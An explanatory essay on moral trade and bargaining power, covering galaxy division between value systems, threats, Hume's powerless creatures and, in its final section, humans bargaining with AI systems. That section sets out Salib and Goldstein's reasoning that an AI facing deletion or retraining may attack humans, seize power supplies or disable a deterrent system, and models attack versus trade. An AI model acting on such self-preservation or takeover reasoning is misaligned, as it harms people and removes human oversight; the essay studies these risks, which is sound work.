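The two groups' values respond differently to resources. Satiable values are nearly fulfilled by a limited amount, while linear values rise in proportion to however much there is. To put invented numbers on this, let *x* be the number of galaxies a group controls. The majority's satiable score is

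100*x*/(*x* + 0.01)

which is already 50 for a hundredth of a galaxy and 99 for a whole one. The utilitarians' linear score is the percentage of the 20 billion galaxies that they control, so the Milky Way alone is worth 0.000000005 to them. Suppose they make up 1 per cent of the population. The table gives rounded scores.

| Division | Majority | Utilitarians |
|---|---|---|
| Majority takes everything | 100 | 0 |
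| Shares in proportion to population | 100 | 1 |
| Milky Way to the majority, the rest to the utilitarians | 99 | 100 |

Dividing the galaxies in proportion to population leaves the utilitarians with 1 point when they could have had nearly 100, and the majority gains only 1 point from this seemingly fair split.

### What could a small minority offer?

The majority would still give up that point, and 20 billion galaxies is a lot to give away for nothing. MacAskill and Moorhouse list several differences between groups that would let a minority offer something in return.

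The table assumes that the majority values all galaxies equally, but many people might care far more about the region around Earth. If everyone started with an equal share of every galaxy, the utilitarians would own 1 per cent of the Milky Way. They could swap it for the majority's share of all the other galaxies, and a majority that cared only about the Milky Way would gain from the trade. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse mentions that people who want the future to remain recognisably human might also be able to trade with people who hope for successors with very different values.

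Groups may also want different things within the same region. Some would look for rocky planets to live on, while others would want to preserve the most beautiful parts of space. Groups may also differ in how much they care about timing. Utilitarians who don't mind when happiness occurs could trade everything they own today for claims on galaxies that nobody will reach for millions of years. The majority could then spend what it receives on people now alive.

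Attitudes to risk provide another reason to trade. Even a very advanced society might not know whether aliens had already settled a distant galaxy. Suppose a claim to ten galaxies has an even chance of being worthless for this reason. The utilitarians would value it as much as five certain galaxies. If the majority owned nothing else, the claim would give it an expected score of 50, while a certain tenth of a galaxy near home would give it 91. The majority would gladly trade the claim for that tenth of a galaxy, and the utilitarians would have given up to fifty times as much. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) predicts that people with satiable values will trade away most of their resources in this way.

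A seller with no use for distant galaxies should accept almost any price, so the minority's small numbers are less of a problem than rival buyers. Suppose everyone is equally rich, 1 per cent are utilitarians, another 9 per cent want as many galaxies as possible for other reasons, and everyone else sells. If the buyers spend equal amounts, the utilitarians get about a tenth of the distant galaxies. Their score is 10, which is much better than 1 but far below 100. MacAskill and Moorhouse's rough guess is that if one person in a thousand had altruistic values, such people would make up about one in a hundred of those with linear values of any kind, which also implies that about a tenth of people have linear values.

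Few people now have ambitions on a cosmic scale, and those ambitions are mostly altruistic. But people who become extremely rich will satisfy their other desires and keep spending on whichever one is never satisfied, which may be selfish. They might collect galaxies, fill them with shrines or happy copies of themselves, or want more of them than a rival has. Today's billionaires own about $16 trillion and give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6 per cent of what that wealth would earn at a 5 per cent return. This is weak evidence about how people a billion times richer would behave, but it doesn't suggest that abundance makes people generous.

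The majority also takes a risk, because it would hold one galaxy beside neighbours with billions, and its safety would depend on a contract signed before space settlement began. MacAskill and Moorhouse think superintelligent machines could make such contracts unbreakable. If they can't, the division creates the kind of shift in power that Powell found leads to war, and the majority would be wise to keep more galaxies than it needs to be content.

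It would also have to care very little about what happens elsewhere. Someone who thinks that a galaxy of identical, permanently blissful minds would be a travesty has a meddling preference about nearly 20 billion galaxies, which a good life in the Milky Way does not satisfy. People who wouldn't allow torture nearby are also unlikely to allow it in another galaxy. A realistic deal would probably include conditions about suffering and some means of checking that they are met.

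### When both sides want everything

Two groups with linear values, like Tomasik's paperclip-maker and staple-maker, can do better if a single good serves both. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine hedonists, who care only about bliss, and another group who care mainly about wisdom. The two might create beings who are both blissful and wise. Suppose the hedonists own 90 per cent of the galaxies and the other group 10 per cent, and each side thinks a galaxy of blissful sages is 80 per cent as good as its own ideal. If each side gives a tenth of all the galaxies to blissful sages, it loses 2 points on its own territory and gains 8 on the other side's. The hedonists' score rises from 90 to 96 and the other group's from 10 to 16.

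If each side thought the shared design was less than half as good as its own ideal, the same exchange would leave both worse off. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this to be usual for linear views, because each view's best use of resources is probably very specific. For example, a mind built for the greatest possible bliss may have no capacity left for wisdom.

Even a perfect good of this kind can only double the scores of two equal partners, as Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor point out in their paper on moral public goods. A hundredfold gain would require something that a hundred different value systems all considered nearly ideal. Smaller gains don't require a near-ideal design. If a hundred groups have equal shares, each can achieve only 1 per cent of its ideal alone, so a design that all of them thought 2 per cent as good as their ideal would double everyone's score.

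People with similar moral views can have less to trade than people with dissimilar ones, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call a "narcissism of small differences". Suppose Annie and Bob both think worship is supremely important, but they worship different gods, and no act of worship honours both. Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie might please Claudia by building her temples on land without forest, but she can please Bob only by giving up some of her own worship.

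Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor see more promise in goods that everyone values a little. Suppose a million people own a galaxy each. Each would most like to fill it with simulations of themselves, and values a galaxy of happy civilisations a thousandth as much, whoever owns it. Nobody values anyone else's simulations. If they all create simulations of themselves, each scores 1. If they all create happy civilisations instead, each gets a million galaxies of something worth a thousandth as much, and scores 1,000.

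However, each of them would do slightly better by keeping their own simulations while the other 999,999 switched. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs will fail if one person refuses. If 90 per cent is enough, each person can hope that enough others will sign. People might even alter their own minds to stop caring about happy civilisations, so that nobody would ask them to contribute. The three researchers therefore favour taxation by an elected government. Taxation could produce the gain, but it would not be a voluntary trade, because people who did not value the shared good would also have to pay for it.

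In *Liberalism Forever*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib object to the idea that linear values leave little to trade. They argue that MacAskill and Moorhouse treat total resources as fixed. One civilisation could specialise in propulsion and another in turning matter into computers, and the two could trade. Because more of the universe moves out of reach every year, faster ships would leave both with more galaxies.

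Trades based on specialisation do exist, but their gains don't come from moral differences, and they do little for a small group. If specialisation gives everyone 10 per cent more galaxies, a group with one galaxy in a thousand still has only one in a thousand. The rest go to purposes it may consider worthless.

### Threats

Parties that can make binding promises can also make binding threats. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. In a trade, she might agree to treat her animals better in return for some of his land. In a threat, she commits to mistreating large numbers of animals, which she has no other reason to keep, unless he gives her the land. If Bob turns down a trade, he is no worse off than if Alice had never existed. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that once she has threatened him, he will probably think the world is worse than if she had never existed, whether or not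 he gives in.

Threats do damage even if everyone gives in to them, because people too decent to make threats could lose most of their resources to people who do make them. They do more damage if someone carries them out, for example because the victim thought the threat was a bluff. How much worse this makes the future depends on how a moral view weighs bad things against good. Suppose carrying out threats uses 1 per cent of all resources and the other 99 per cent goes to good ends. If good and bad count equally, the total is 99 − 1 = 98. If bad counts a hundred times as much, the total is 99 − 100 = −1, which is worse than an empty universe.

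Some satiable views are even more sensitive because they apply separate upper limits to good and bad before subtracting the bad from the good, instead of subtracting first and limiting the result. *No Easy Eutopia* applies this method to a civilisation that occupies all 10²² stars within reach. If one happy solar system is enough to get more than halfway to the limit for good, and the view treats good and bad alike, then one miserable solar system gets more than halfway to the limit for bad. That system cancels more than half the value of all the others. A common-sense majority with such a view would want inspectors in every galaxy it gave up.

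The parties could outlaw extortion, but MacAskill and Moorhouse are not sure that all of them would agree to a law that reliably prevented it, or that the law would last. Those who expected to gain from threats would have a reason to refuse. A potential victim could also adopt a firm policy of never giving in, which removes the reason to threaten them, provided the other party learns of the policy before committing to the threat.

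MacAskill and Moorhouse also cite Tobias Baumann's work on surrogate goals. Bob would adopt an additional aim that mattered to him as much as the animals did, such as preventing anyone from carving a certain meaningless shape. Alice could then threaten to carve the shape instead, and no animal would suffer if she carried out the threat. But she would have to believe that Bob really cared about the shape, and she could still use the threat to take his land.

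Researchers have published little about threats, partly because they worry that discussing threats could make them more common. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit they have not studied the problem closely, but think preventing threats is worth considerable sacrifice.

### How good a future trade could bring

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask, for each kind of moral view, whether trade would produce a mostly great future if that view were correct. They define a mostly great future as one more than half as good as the best that humanity could realistically achieve. The table gives their answers.

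| If the correct view is | Some threats carried out | Threats prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Satiable, counts good and bad together, bad not much heavier | Likely | Likely |
| Satiable, counts them together, bad much heavier | Unlikely | Likely |
| Satiable, counts them separately | Unlikely | Likely |
| Linear, bad not much heavier | Unlikely unless one good serves many views | Unlikely unless one good serves many views |
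| Linear, bad much heavier | Unlikely | Unlikely |

Preventing threats therefore helps most if the correct view is satiable. Nobody knows which view is correct, so the two authors also recommend making sure that easily satisfied views get the small share they need, because this takes so little from the others. MacAskill estimates that if humanity survives, the future will on average be only about 5 to 10 per cent as good as it could be.

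These answers assume that people with the right values have something to bargain with. If only a few people hold power, none of them may have the right values. A majority could also ban what a minority values most. MacAskill compares this to the criminalisation of MDMA and psychedelic drugs in most rich countries, which a hedonist might regard as a ban on some of the best goods money can buy.

When people bargain matters too, because some become harder to satisfy as they grow richer. Suppose a person's score is the square root of the dollars they spend on comfort, plus 0.025 for each dollar they spend on simulations of themselves. Their first $100 of comfort is worth 10 points. Once they have spent $400 on comfort, they do better to spend the rest on simulations, and every further $100 is worth only 2.5 points. A comfortable life will give them much of what they want if they bargain while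 poor, but if they bargain once they are rich, they will compete with everyone else for galaxies.

### Leaving it to markets and democracy

Goldstein and Salib, who think that writers like MacAskill and Moorhouse underrate existing institutions, would let markets allocate the galaxies and rely on democratic governments to correct market failures. They argue that whoever claims a galaxy first won't necessarily keep it, because owners tend to sell to those with a more valuable use for what they own. Rockefeller and Carnegie dominated oil and steel in their day, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets now.

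Forethought's *Liberalism Forever*, a podcast interview with Moorhouse, suggests that auctions might work better than giving everyone an equal share. An auction could produce much of the galaxy division without anyone planning it, since the majority would bid for the Milky Way and the utilitarians for everything else. But bids depend on wealth as well as how much people care, so a group with no money would get nothing.

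Goldstein and Salib propose to address inequality by taxing the rich and transferring money to everyone else. A utilitarian with an ordinary citizen's income could then buy distant galaxies from people who didn't want them. They draw on a model by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson in which democracy makes such transfers last. An elite that fears a revolution can offer the poor money today, but the poor expect the payments to stop once the danger has passed. If the poor can vote, they can keep the payments coming. One difficulty, raised in the interview, is that loyal AI officials and soldiers could let an autocrat rule without needing anyone's support.

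Their account of externalities, costs or benefits to people outside a deal, fits moral disagreement less well. They argue that harmful externalities are almost always local, such as the danger a driver poses to others on the road. As AI makes negotiation easier, the people affected could increasingly bargain with whoever causes the harm. But moral objections aren't local, and someone who hates cruelty will object to a cruel factory in any galaxy. Paying the owner to stop would create the same bad incentive as paying people to give up meat, and the minds inside the factory may have no way to bargain for themselves.

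Goldstein and Salib expect disagreement to widen as new kinds of minds appear, and they think democracy is well suited to handling it. Elected assemblies can work out compromises, and constitutional rights can prevent a majority from deciding some matters. Yet most rich democracies ban the drugs in MacAskill's example, so existing rights don't protect everything a minority values. A constitution for the galaxies would have to protect uses of resources that most voters found pointless or repellent.

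The two pairs of authors also differ over how long a deal should last. Goldstein and Salib value elections partly because losers accept defeat when they expect another chance, which means every policy is provisional. They see no clear reason why groups with different values would want a very long deal enforced by AI when contracts and laws already offer commitments of various lengths. The utilitarians in the galaxy division would have a reason. They would be making concessions now in return for places their successors will reach in millions of years, and a deal that next century's voters could cancel would be worth little to them. But a permanent deal would also make any mistakes in it permanent. It might be enough to fix the boundaries permanently and let each group change its mind about what to do inside them.

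One question underlying these disputes is whether to aim for the best possible future at all. Goldstein and Salib compare a small group that seizes power with good intentions with a society that keeps its markets and elections. If the group has a 20 per cent chance of achieving half of all possible value, its plan is worth 10 per cent on average. A liberal society certain to achieve 45 per cent is far better. They would choose liberal institutions even if these achieved only 10 per cent, as long as nothing else did better.

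A reader in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* made a similar objection. He asked why we shouldn't concentrate on making society reliably better than it is now, if threats and other obstacles will probably keep trade from reaching the best futures. Moorhouse agreed that a desperate gamble on a great future could be wrong even if it had the highest expected value. He hoped that aiming high and improving things step by step would mostly require the same actions, such as preventing the concentration of power.

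## Hume's powerless creatures and the limits of mutual advantage

The few utilitarians who want the distant galaxies own things that other people will accept in exchange, but some beings have nothing to exchange and cannot retaliate. In *Of Justice*, a section of the *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagines such a species living among humans. Its members can reason, but they are so weak in body and mind that they could never make us feel their resentment, however badly we treated them. Hume thinks "the laws of humanity" would bind us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice and they could own nothing that we wanted for ourselves.

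Hume argues that justice exists only because it is useful. If nature gave everyone more than they could want, nobody would bother with property. After a shipwreck, people may grab whatever will save them without asking who owned it. Between people of roughly equal strength, rules about property prevent constant fighting, so each side gains by keeping them. But we would gain nothing by keeping such rules with creatures that couldn't resist us. They would hold their possessions only by our permission, and only our kindness would restrain us.

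Hume says humans are plainly in this position with regard to animals. He adds that Europeans imagined themselves equally superior to the native peoples of America, and so threw off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". His example gives little reason to rely on gentle usage, since the Europeans who decided they owed no justice did not treat people kindly either.

### Where the bargaining starts

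The philosopher David Gauthier based morality on mutual advantage in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He saw moral rules as limits on self-interest that rational people would accept because each does better if everyone follows the rules. He accepted that this morality excludes those with nothing to contribute, including animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities.

Gauthier does protect weak people whose cooperation others want. He adapted a condition from John Locke, which he calls the proviso. It forbids making others worse off than they could expect to be if one were absent, "except where this is necessary to avoid worsening one's own position", as quoted in Lehning's *Right constraints* (1990). The proviso therefore allows people to withhold help but not to profit by harming others.

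Suppose two farmers would each grow 10 sacks of grain if the other didn't exist. If the stronger raided the weaker, he would end up with 11 sacks and his victim with 3. The total would be lower because raiding and guarding take time away from farming. If they worked together, they could grow 24 sacks between them. The table is based on the assumption that they share the gain from working together equally.

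| | Stronger farmer | Weaker farmer |
|---|---|---|
| Each farms as if alone | 10 | 10 |
| The stronger raids the weaker | 11 | 3 |
| Agreement that starts from the raids | 16 | 8 |
| Agreement that starts from separate farms | 12 | 12 |

Under the proviso, the farmers have to start from their separate farms. The economist James Buchanan, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups with Gauthier in the Hobbesian tradition, starts instead from the distribution that force produces. In *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), people first hold whatever they can seize and defend, then agree to disarm because raids and guards waste effort. The weaker farmer gains 5 sacks by signing, but ends up with less than the 10 he would have had if his neighbour had left him alone.

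Gauthier argues that the stronger farmer should settle for 12 sacks, even though he could hold out for 16, because people keep an agreement willingly only if it didn't begin with coercion. If the weaker farmer refuses to work for less than 12, the stronger does better to give in than to keep raiding for 11. But if raids brought in 14, he would do better to keep raiding. Lehning objects that the farmers never agree to the proviso, because Gauthier puts it in place before the bargaining begins. Lehning thinks the theory would be stronger if people first had to agree on a starting point.

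The proviso does not protect Hume's creatures. Gauthier requires people to enter the bargain without having taken advantage of anyone else, but then narrows "anyone" to "any other co-operator". Lehning also finds it odd that people bring unequal strength and talent to the bargain, yet an ideally rational self represents each of them, so nobody loses by being a poor negotiator. Even a brilliant negotiator could not help a hen, because the farmer can take the eggs he wants without her agreement.

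### Can mutual advantage include the vulnerable?

Martha Nussbaum made the best-known objection to this tradition in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006). In an earlier essay, *Beyond the social contract* (Nussbaum 2004), she argues that the tradition fails people with disabilities, poor countries and animals, because a contract for mutual advantage among rough equals covers only those who can cooperate fully. She bases justice instead on the dignity of a needy, social animal, which does not depend on how well the animal reasons or how much it produces.

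Countries are not rough equals either. Nussbaum (2005), in *Mutual Advantage and Global Inequality*, opens with United Nations figures on the ratio of income in the richest country to income in the poorest, which rose from about 3 to 1 in 1820 to 72 to 1 in 1992.

Rawls is one of her targets, although he refused to let bargaining strength decide what is just. *Contractarianism and cooperation* (Stark, 2009) illustrates this with Marty and Mary, who will receive $100 if they agree how to divide it. Marty is desperate for the money and Mary hardly cares, so Mary can insist on $75. Rawls would not call that division just, even though both gain and both agree. In his theory, people choose principles without knowing their own talents or position, so they can't exploit these advantages. But Rawls also assumed that every citizen is able to cooperate fully, and critics took this to exclude many disabled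 people.

Stark defends him by separating the question of who has a claim to justice from the question of how those who produce things together should share them. People have a claim to justice because they are persons, with a sense of justice and an idea of what makes life good. The assumption about cooperation matters only for the second question, and a society can settle separately what it owes to those who can't take part. This answers the objection for someone whose body prevents them from working, but not for a hen, and perhaps not for a person with a very severe cognitive disability.

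Vanderschraaf (2011), in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, examines the objection from within the mutual-advantage tradition. He calls people vulnerable if their own efforts can't add to what everyone produces together, and he offers a model in which self-interested people help them anyway. This works because able people deal with each other repeatedly and can make their help to one another depend on how each treats the vulnerable.

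Suppose ten farmers help with each other's harvests, which is worth 10 a year to each. They also have a rule that each gives 1 a year to a neighbour who is too ill to work, and that nobody helps a farmer who doesn't give. A farmer who refuses saves 1 but loses 10, so even a selfish farmer gives. Each ends up 9 a year better off than without help.

The economist Robert Sugden, who has worked in the same tradition, disagrees. In *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, he argues that giving aid like this is not mutually advantageous and that, on Hume's theory, it creates duties of humanity and not of justice. The farmers' whole set of rules benefits everyone compared with no cooperation at all, but it leaves each farmer 1 worse off than the same rules without the gift, so they would all do better to drop the gift together. The second comparison, which is Sugden's,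 seems the more natural test of whether the gift itself benefits the farmers. But people rarely renegotiate all their customs at once, and a farmer who tried to drop this one alone would lose his harvest help.

A bigger weakness is that the farmers could enforce almost any rule this way. If nobody helped a farmer who *did* give to the sick man, they would all let the sick man starve. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* separates the objection that mutual advantage can never protect the vulnerable from the objection that whether it does is a matter of luck. A single model is enough to refute the first. The paper grants, in response to the second, that no guarantee is available.

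### What a 1 per cent chance is worth

Very weak parties can do better from a bargain than their strength suggests, as long as they have some. Take Tomasik's animal welfarists and deep ecologists, and suppose the welfarists have only a 1 per cent chance of winning control. Without a deal, the welfarists can expect 1 and the ecologists 99. On the curved frontier, where *D* = 100 − *A*²/100, the Nash bargaining solution maximises

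(*A* − 1)(1 − *A*²/100)

Setting the derivative to zero gives 3*A*² − 2*A* − 100 = 0, so *A* is 6.1 and *D* is 99.6. The welfarists get six times what they could expect from the race. If we read *A* as a share of wild suffering, the deal removes about 6 per cent of it.

The welfarists do so well because the ecologists lose almost nothing by their first concessions. The ecologists lose a hundredth of a point by removing the first 1 per cent of suffering and less than 0.4 of a point by removing 6.1 per cent, and in return they no longer run a 1 per cent risk of losing everything. On the straight frontier, where every point one side gains is a point the other loses, the welfarists get exactly the 1 point they started with. The table gives the welfarists' score for several odds.

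| Welfarists' chance of winning | Curved frontier | Straight frontier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6.1 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.58 | 0.01 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

Hume's creatures are in the bottom row. The ecologists could remove 1 per cent of wild suffering by giving up a hundredth of a point, but they already have 100 points, and no deal can give them more.

A curved frontier helps a weak party most when the strong side can provide what that party most wants at little loss to itself. If the ecologists were the ones with a 1 per cent chance, they would get only 1.5 points, because the welfarists' first concession is to spare a few of the animals that ecologists love most, and the welfarists lose about half a point for each point the ecologists gain.

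A party can also be too weak to be worth negotiating with. The strong side's gain from a deal is always smaller than the risk that the deal removes. If the time and trouble of negotiating sets the ecologists back a tenth of a point, they have no reason to meet a party whose chance of winning is 1 in 1,000 or less, and they can treat it as though it were powerless.

The ecologists also have a reason to keep their opponents weak. In a bargain with welfarists who have a 20 per cent chance of winning, the ecologists get 88.9. If they could first reduce that chance to zero, they would get 100. Gauthier's proviso would forbid this between people who intend to cooperate, but the ecologists would gain from it under Buchanan's starting point.

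On the curved frontier, the strong also give up little by being kind. Suppose the ecologists care slightly about wild suffering, and value each 1 per cent removed at a tenth of a point. They would then remove 5 per cent without any bargaining, and give up a quarter of a point to do so. That 5 per cent is nearly as much as a 1 per cent chance of winning would have secured. On the straight frontier, the same mild concern would achieve nothing. Gentle usage can therefore achieve a good deal where the strong give up almost nothing by helping, but it soon runs out where they must give up something they value.

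### Pooling strength

The weak can get into a bargain by acting together. Tomasik suggests that people who each want only one immortal copy of themselves could form a collective-bargaining unit, so that others wouldn't have to deal with each of them separately. He compares this to a group insurance plan in which those with more power could get better cover.

Suppose fifty groups share the welfarists' aims, and each has a 1 in 5,000 chance of winning. If the talks themselves would leave the ecologists a tenth of a point worse off, no single group is worth meeting. If the groups can combine their chances, they have a 1 in 100 chance together and can expect a deal worth 6.1.

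A group may have power that none of its members has alone. A thousand workers who walk out can close a factory, even if their employer could easily replace any one of them. In their essay for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse attribute much of the progress against discrimination and cruelty to groups that advocated for themselves through persuasion, protests and strikes. Hume thought the boundaries of justice widen in a similar way, as separate societies come to deal with each other and find it useful to extend their rules.

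Farmed chickens can't do any of this. Humans kill about 200 million of them a day, but their numbers give them no power because they can't organise a strike or understand its purpose.

Future people can't act together with anyone before they exist, but generations overlap, and this gives some of them a little leverage. People now in their twenties can demand that their elders leave them a livable country, and will later face the same demand from their own children. But if a company buries waste that will start to leak in 300 years, everyone who could bargain with it will be dead by then. Each generation in between could pass the problem on to the next.

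Digital minds could be in a much stronger position than Hume's creatures. Those that did valuable work might be able to refuse to do it, and many copies of the same program might find it easy to act together. But their makers could prevent this. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that people could design digital minds never to complain, and even to enjoy a kind of servitude that might still be bad. Hume's creatures, by contrast, resented their treatment. If claims to justice depend on being able to make trouble, a manufacturer can avoid those claims by building minds that never want to make any.

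### Sponsors

The interests of powerless creatures can also enter a bargain through people who care about them, whom we can call sponsors. When Victoria donates in exchange for Paul becoming vegetarian, she brings the interests of animals into a bargain that the animals could never have made themselves. Tomasik's welfarists do the same for wild animals.

A sponsored being counts for as much as its sponsor is willing and able to pay, which may have little to do with how much it suffers. Suppose a farmer keeps 10,000 hens in cages, and moving them to an open barn would cost him $20,000 a year. If 50 people offer him $300 each, he will turn down their $15,000 and keep the cages. If 100 people make the same offer, he will accept and be $10,000 better off. But if a supermarket that wants cheaper eggs then offers him $15,000 to keep the cages, he will take that instead, even though the hens' need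 for space hasn't changed.

Sponsors of chickens may also misjudge what would help them. A customer who likes the look of a green field may pay extra for grass when the chickens would gain more from being a breed that doesn't grow too heavy for its legs. With wild animals, people disagree even about which changes would be improvements. An ecologist who wants to preserve a herd of deer as it is and a welfarist who wants to spare the deer from starving might both claim to speak for them.

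Future people have many potential sponsors, since most parents care what happens to their grandchildren. Strangers who will live in 300 years are harder to sponsor. Someone could pay a landowner today to leave a forest standing for that long, but the buyer won't be alive to check, and the owner's heirs may prefer to sell the timber. The deal needs an institution that will outlast both parties and keep serving the deal's purpose.

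Sponsors of future people also disagree about which people they represent. On some views, it is good to create more happy lives, and on others nobody loses anything by never being born. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people who don't exist can't object to not existing. One sponsor might therefore pay to settle the land with as many happy people as it can support, while another pays to keep the population small.

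Digital minds are more likely to be treated decently if others have to give up little to do so. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that even if most people care little about the welfare of digital beings, a minority could improve it considerably by trading, as long as the improvement requires little sacrifice. In one of Tomasik's examples, a company trains its robots with a very effective method that makes them suffer. Campaigners demand a ban, and after a long fight the legislature allows the method only where the company can show an ethics committee a clear need. The robots then suffer much less, though those the company needs most still suffer.

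He also imagines a later market in which people who want to prevent suffering pay others to run slightly costlier programs that don't suffer. They would pay with stars and planets they might otherwise have controlled. This works only if sponsors can tell which programs suffer. A mind designed to be content would not ask for help, and sponsors might pay to help a program that feels nothing but complains eloquently.

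Having a sponsor can even be dangerous, because it gives extortionists a reason to threaten a being they would otherwise ignore. If someone will pay to protect digital minds, an extortionist can create a million of them and demand money not to hurt them.

Sponsors' strength also changes over time, and a deal reflects the strength they have when the parties make it. Tomasik describes a farmer named Joe who believes that Black Americans ought to be slaves. Tomasik expects any compromise between Joe and his opponents to be more than 99 per cent against slavery, because Joe's side has so little power left. When slaveholders were dominant, the same method would have produced a compromise mostly in their favour.

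The sponsors of animals may gain much more influence in the coming decades, as Tomasik expects, but so far the number of farmed animals has grown faster than that influence. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 it was killing more than 70 billion land animals a year.

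## Humans beside AI systems that can trade and merge

Humans may one day be too weak to bargain with AI systems, as hens are with a farmer. People who expect this often say that we don't trade with ants, meaning that ants have nothing we want and that if they did, we could take it. Katja Grace (2023), in *We Don't Trade with Ants*, thinks this is mostly wrong. Ants could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of skyscrapers, chase other insects off crops, or check a wall for leaks. We can't get these services by force, because robbing a nest yields only dirt and crumbs.

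Grace estimates what such work would cost. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, about $3 worth of sugar, and $5 might tempt them away from foraging. She guesses that for this price a colony could clean the floor of a small cafeteria, while a human cleaner in the United States charges about $35 an hour. We don't hire ants because we can't tell them what we want or what we would pay. If we could explain that there would be honey in the garden once they left the kitchen, both sides would gain. AI systems can already talk to us, so this obstacle won't arise with them.

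Speech might not be enough for trade. An ant that could talk still wouldn't know what was worth reporting from inside a wall, and humans might be equally unable to grasp what a superintelligence wanted done. Grace answers that simple trades need few shared ideas. She concedes a more serious difference: ants can do things we can't, while AI systems will probably eventually be able to do everything humans do. Humans would then be less useful to them than talking ants would be to us.

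Grace points out that even a creature with no skills can offer to move out of the way. But that offer is worth only as much as the trouble the creature could cause by staying.

### Hiring someone worse than yourself

Salib and Goldstein, who would leave the galaxies to markets and democracy, expect human work to keep its value for longer than most people think. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026), they describe Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs an hour and charges $300. Alice hires Betty anyway, because she would give up $500 in fees by doing the return herself. Betty has what economists call a comparative advantage in tax returns, even though Alice is faster at them. An AI whose only goal was to discover prime numbers might hire humans to look after its computers for the same reason.

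Alice is short of time, but an AI can copy itself, so it is more likely to be short of chips or energy. Suppose a computer needs repairing, and the AI can use a robot or hire a human. The figures are invented.

| | Chip time | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Robot controlled by the AI | 5 hours | 2 kWh |
| Human, including food and heating | None | 40 kWh |

An AI with plenty of energy but too few chips would hire the human. If energy were scarce, the human would cost twenty times as much as the robot. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let humans starve. They hope that a more capable AI would build fusion reactors and run short of chips instead. But making chips also takes energy, land and materials, so an AI that could build as many chip factories as it wanted would probably end up short of something humans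 need.

Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a living wage, because the human's help might be worth something to the AI but less than the cost of a day's food.

The biggest gap in the argument is that it compares trade only with the two sides leaving each other alone, and ignores the possibility that the AI takes what humans own. Suppose an AI would have 100 units of resources if it ignored humans and 105 if it traded with them. If it seized everything they own, it would gain 40 units and lose 10 in the fighting, leaving it with 130. Both sides do better by trading than by ignoring each other, but the AI does best by robbing the humans.

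Salib and Goldstein mention in a footnote that humans could set up a system to destroy whatever an AI would want to seize. They compare it to Russia's "Dead Hand", which could launch nuclear weapons even after the country's leaders had died. If the system destroyed three-quarters of what humans own, robbery would leave the AI with 100 units, less than it would get from trade. The threat would deter the AI only if the AI believed it, and the AI would have strong reason to try to disable the system first.

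### Contract rights for AIs

Salib and Goldstein mainly propose making trade worth more than robbery. They begin with present law, under which a company owns the AI systems it makes. If a system pursues aims of its own, the company will want to delete or retrain it, and governments will back the company. An AI that wants to keep its aims therefore has a reason to disable humans first. Shutting the system down benefits the company most, but the AI's retaliation could harm anyone.

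They model this as a game in which humans and AIs each choose to attack or ignore the other. An attack is an attempt to permanently stop the other side from pursuing its goals, even just by deleting a program. The table gives the humans' result first.

| | AIs attack | AIs ignore humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans ignore AIs** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

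The bottom right cell is mutual toleration, which both sides prefer to mutual attack. But each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000.

Humans could promise not to shut AIs down, but they would get nothing in return and could break the promise later. A contract not to attack each other would be no better, because if one side attacked and won, no court would be left to enforce it.

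Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI could then invent a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and an ordinary court could enforce the deal. In their model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 exchanges each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained from a successful attack. Peace is therefore the better choice if both sides expect to trade for that long.

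The model leaves out discounting, the practice of valuing later gains less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just increase the number of exchanges needed. But if the discount is too large, no number of exchanges is enough. Suppose there is a fixed chance *r* after each exchange that trade will end, perhaps because the AI no longer needs human help. The expected number of exchanges is then 1/*r*, and the expected gain is 3/*r*. If *r* is one in a thousand, the expected gain is 3,000, less than the 5,000 from a successful attack. Trade is better only if *r* is below 0.06 per cent. That is about a 20 per cent chance each year that trade will end if the parties trade daily, and less than 1 per cent if they trade monthly.

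Peace is less stable when trade has a known end date. An AI that expects to need humans for only another 1,000 exchanges can gain 3,000 by trading or 5,000 by attacking. Humans who foresee this have a reason to attack earlier, as declining states do in Powell's model of war. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their peaceful result depends on trade having no predetermined end.

What each side expects the other to do matters even if trade can continue indefinitely. Suppose a side that trades gets 6,000 in total if the other trades too, and nothing if the other attacks. A side that attacks gets 5,000 if the other trades, and 1,000 if the other also attacks. Trading is then the better choice only if the other side is more likely than not to trade. If peaceful trade is worth 10,000 instead, trading is better whenever the chance that the other side trades is above one in six. Salib and Goldstein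 think a law granting rights to AIs would help each side to expect peace from the other.

The rights Salib and Goldstein propose would also give AIs something to lose. A court can fine an AI that owns property, but it can do little to threaten an AI that already expects to be deleted. Salib and Goldstein would not let AIs copy or improve themselves at will, since either could quickly change the balance of power. They would also limit AIs' privacy so that humans could judge how strong the AIs were. They say that rights would make no difference to an AI that could defeat humanity with almost no risk or use of resources.

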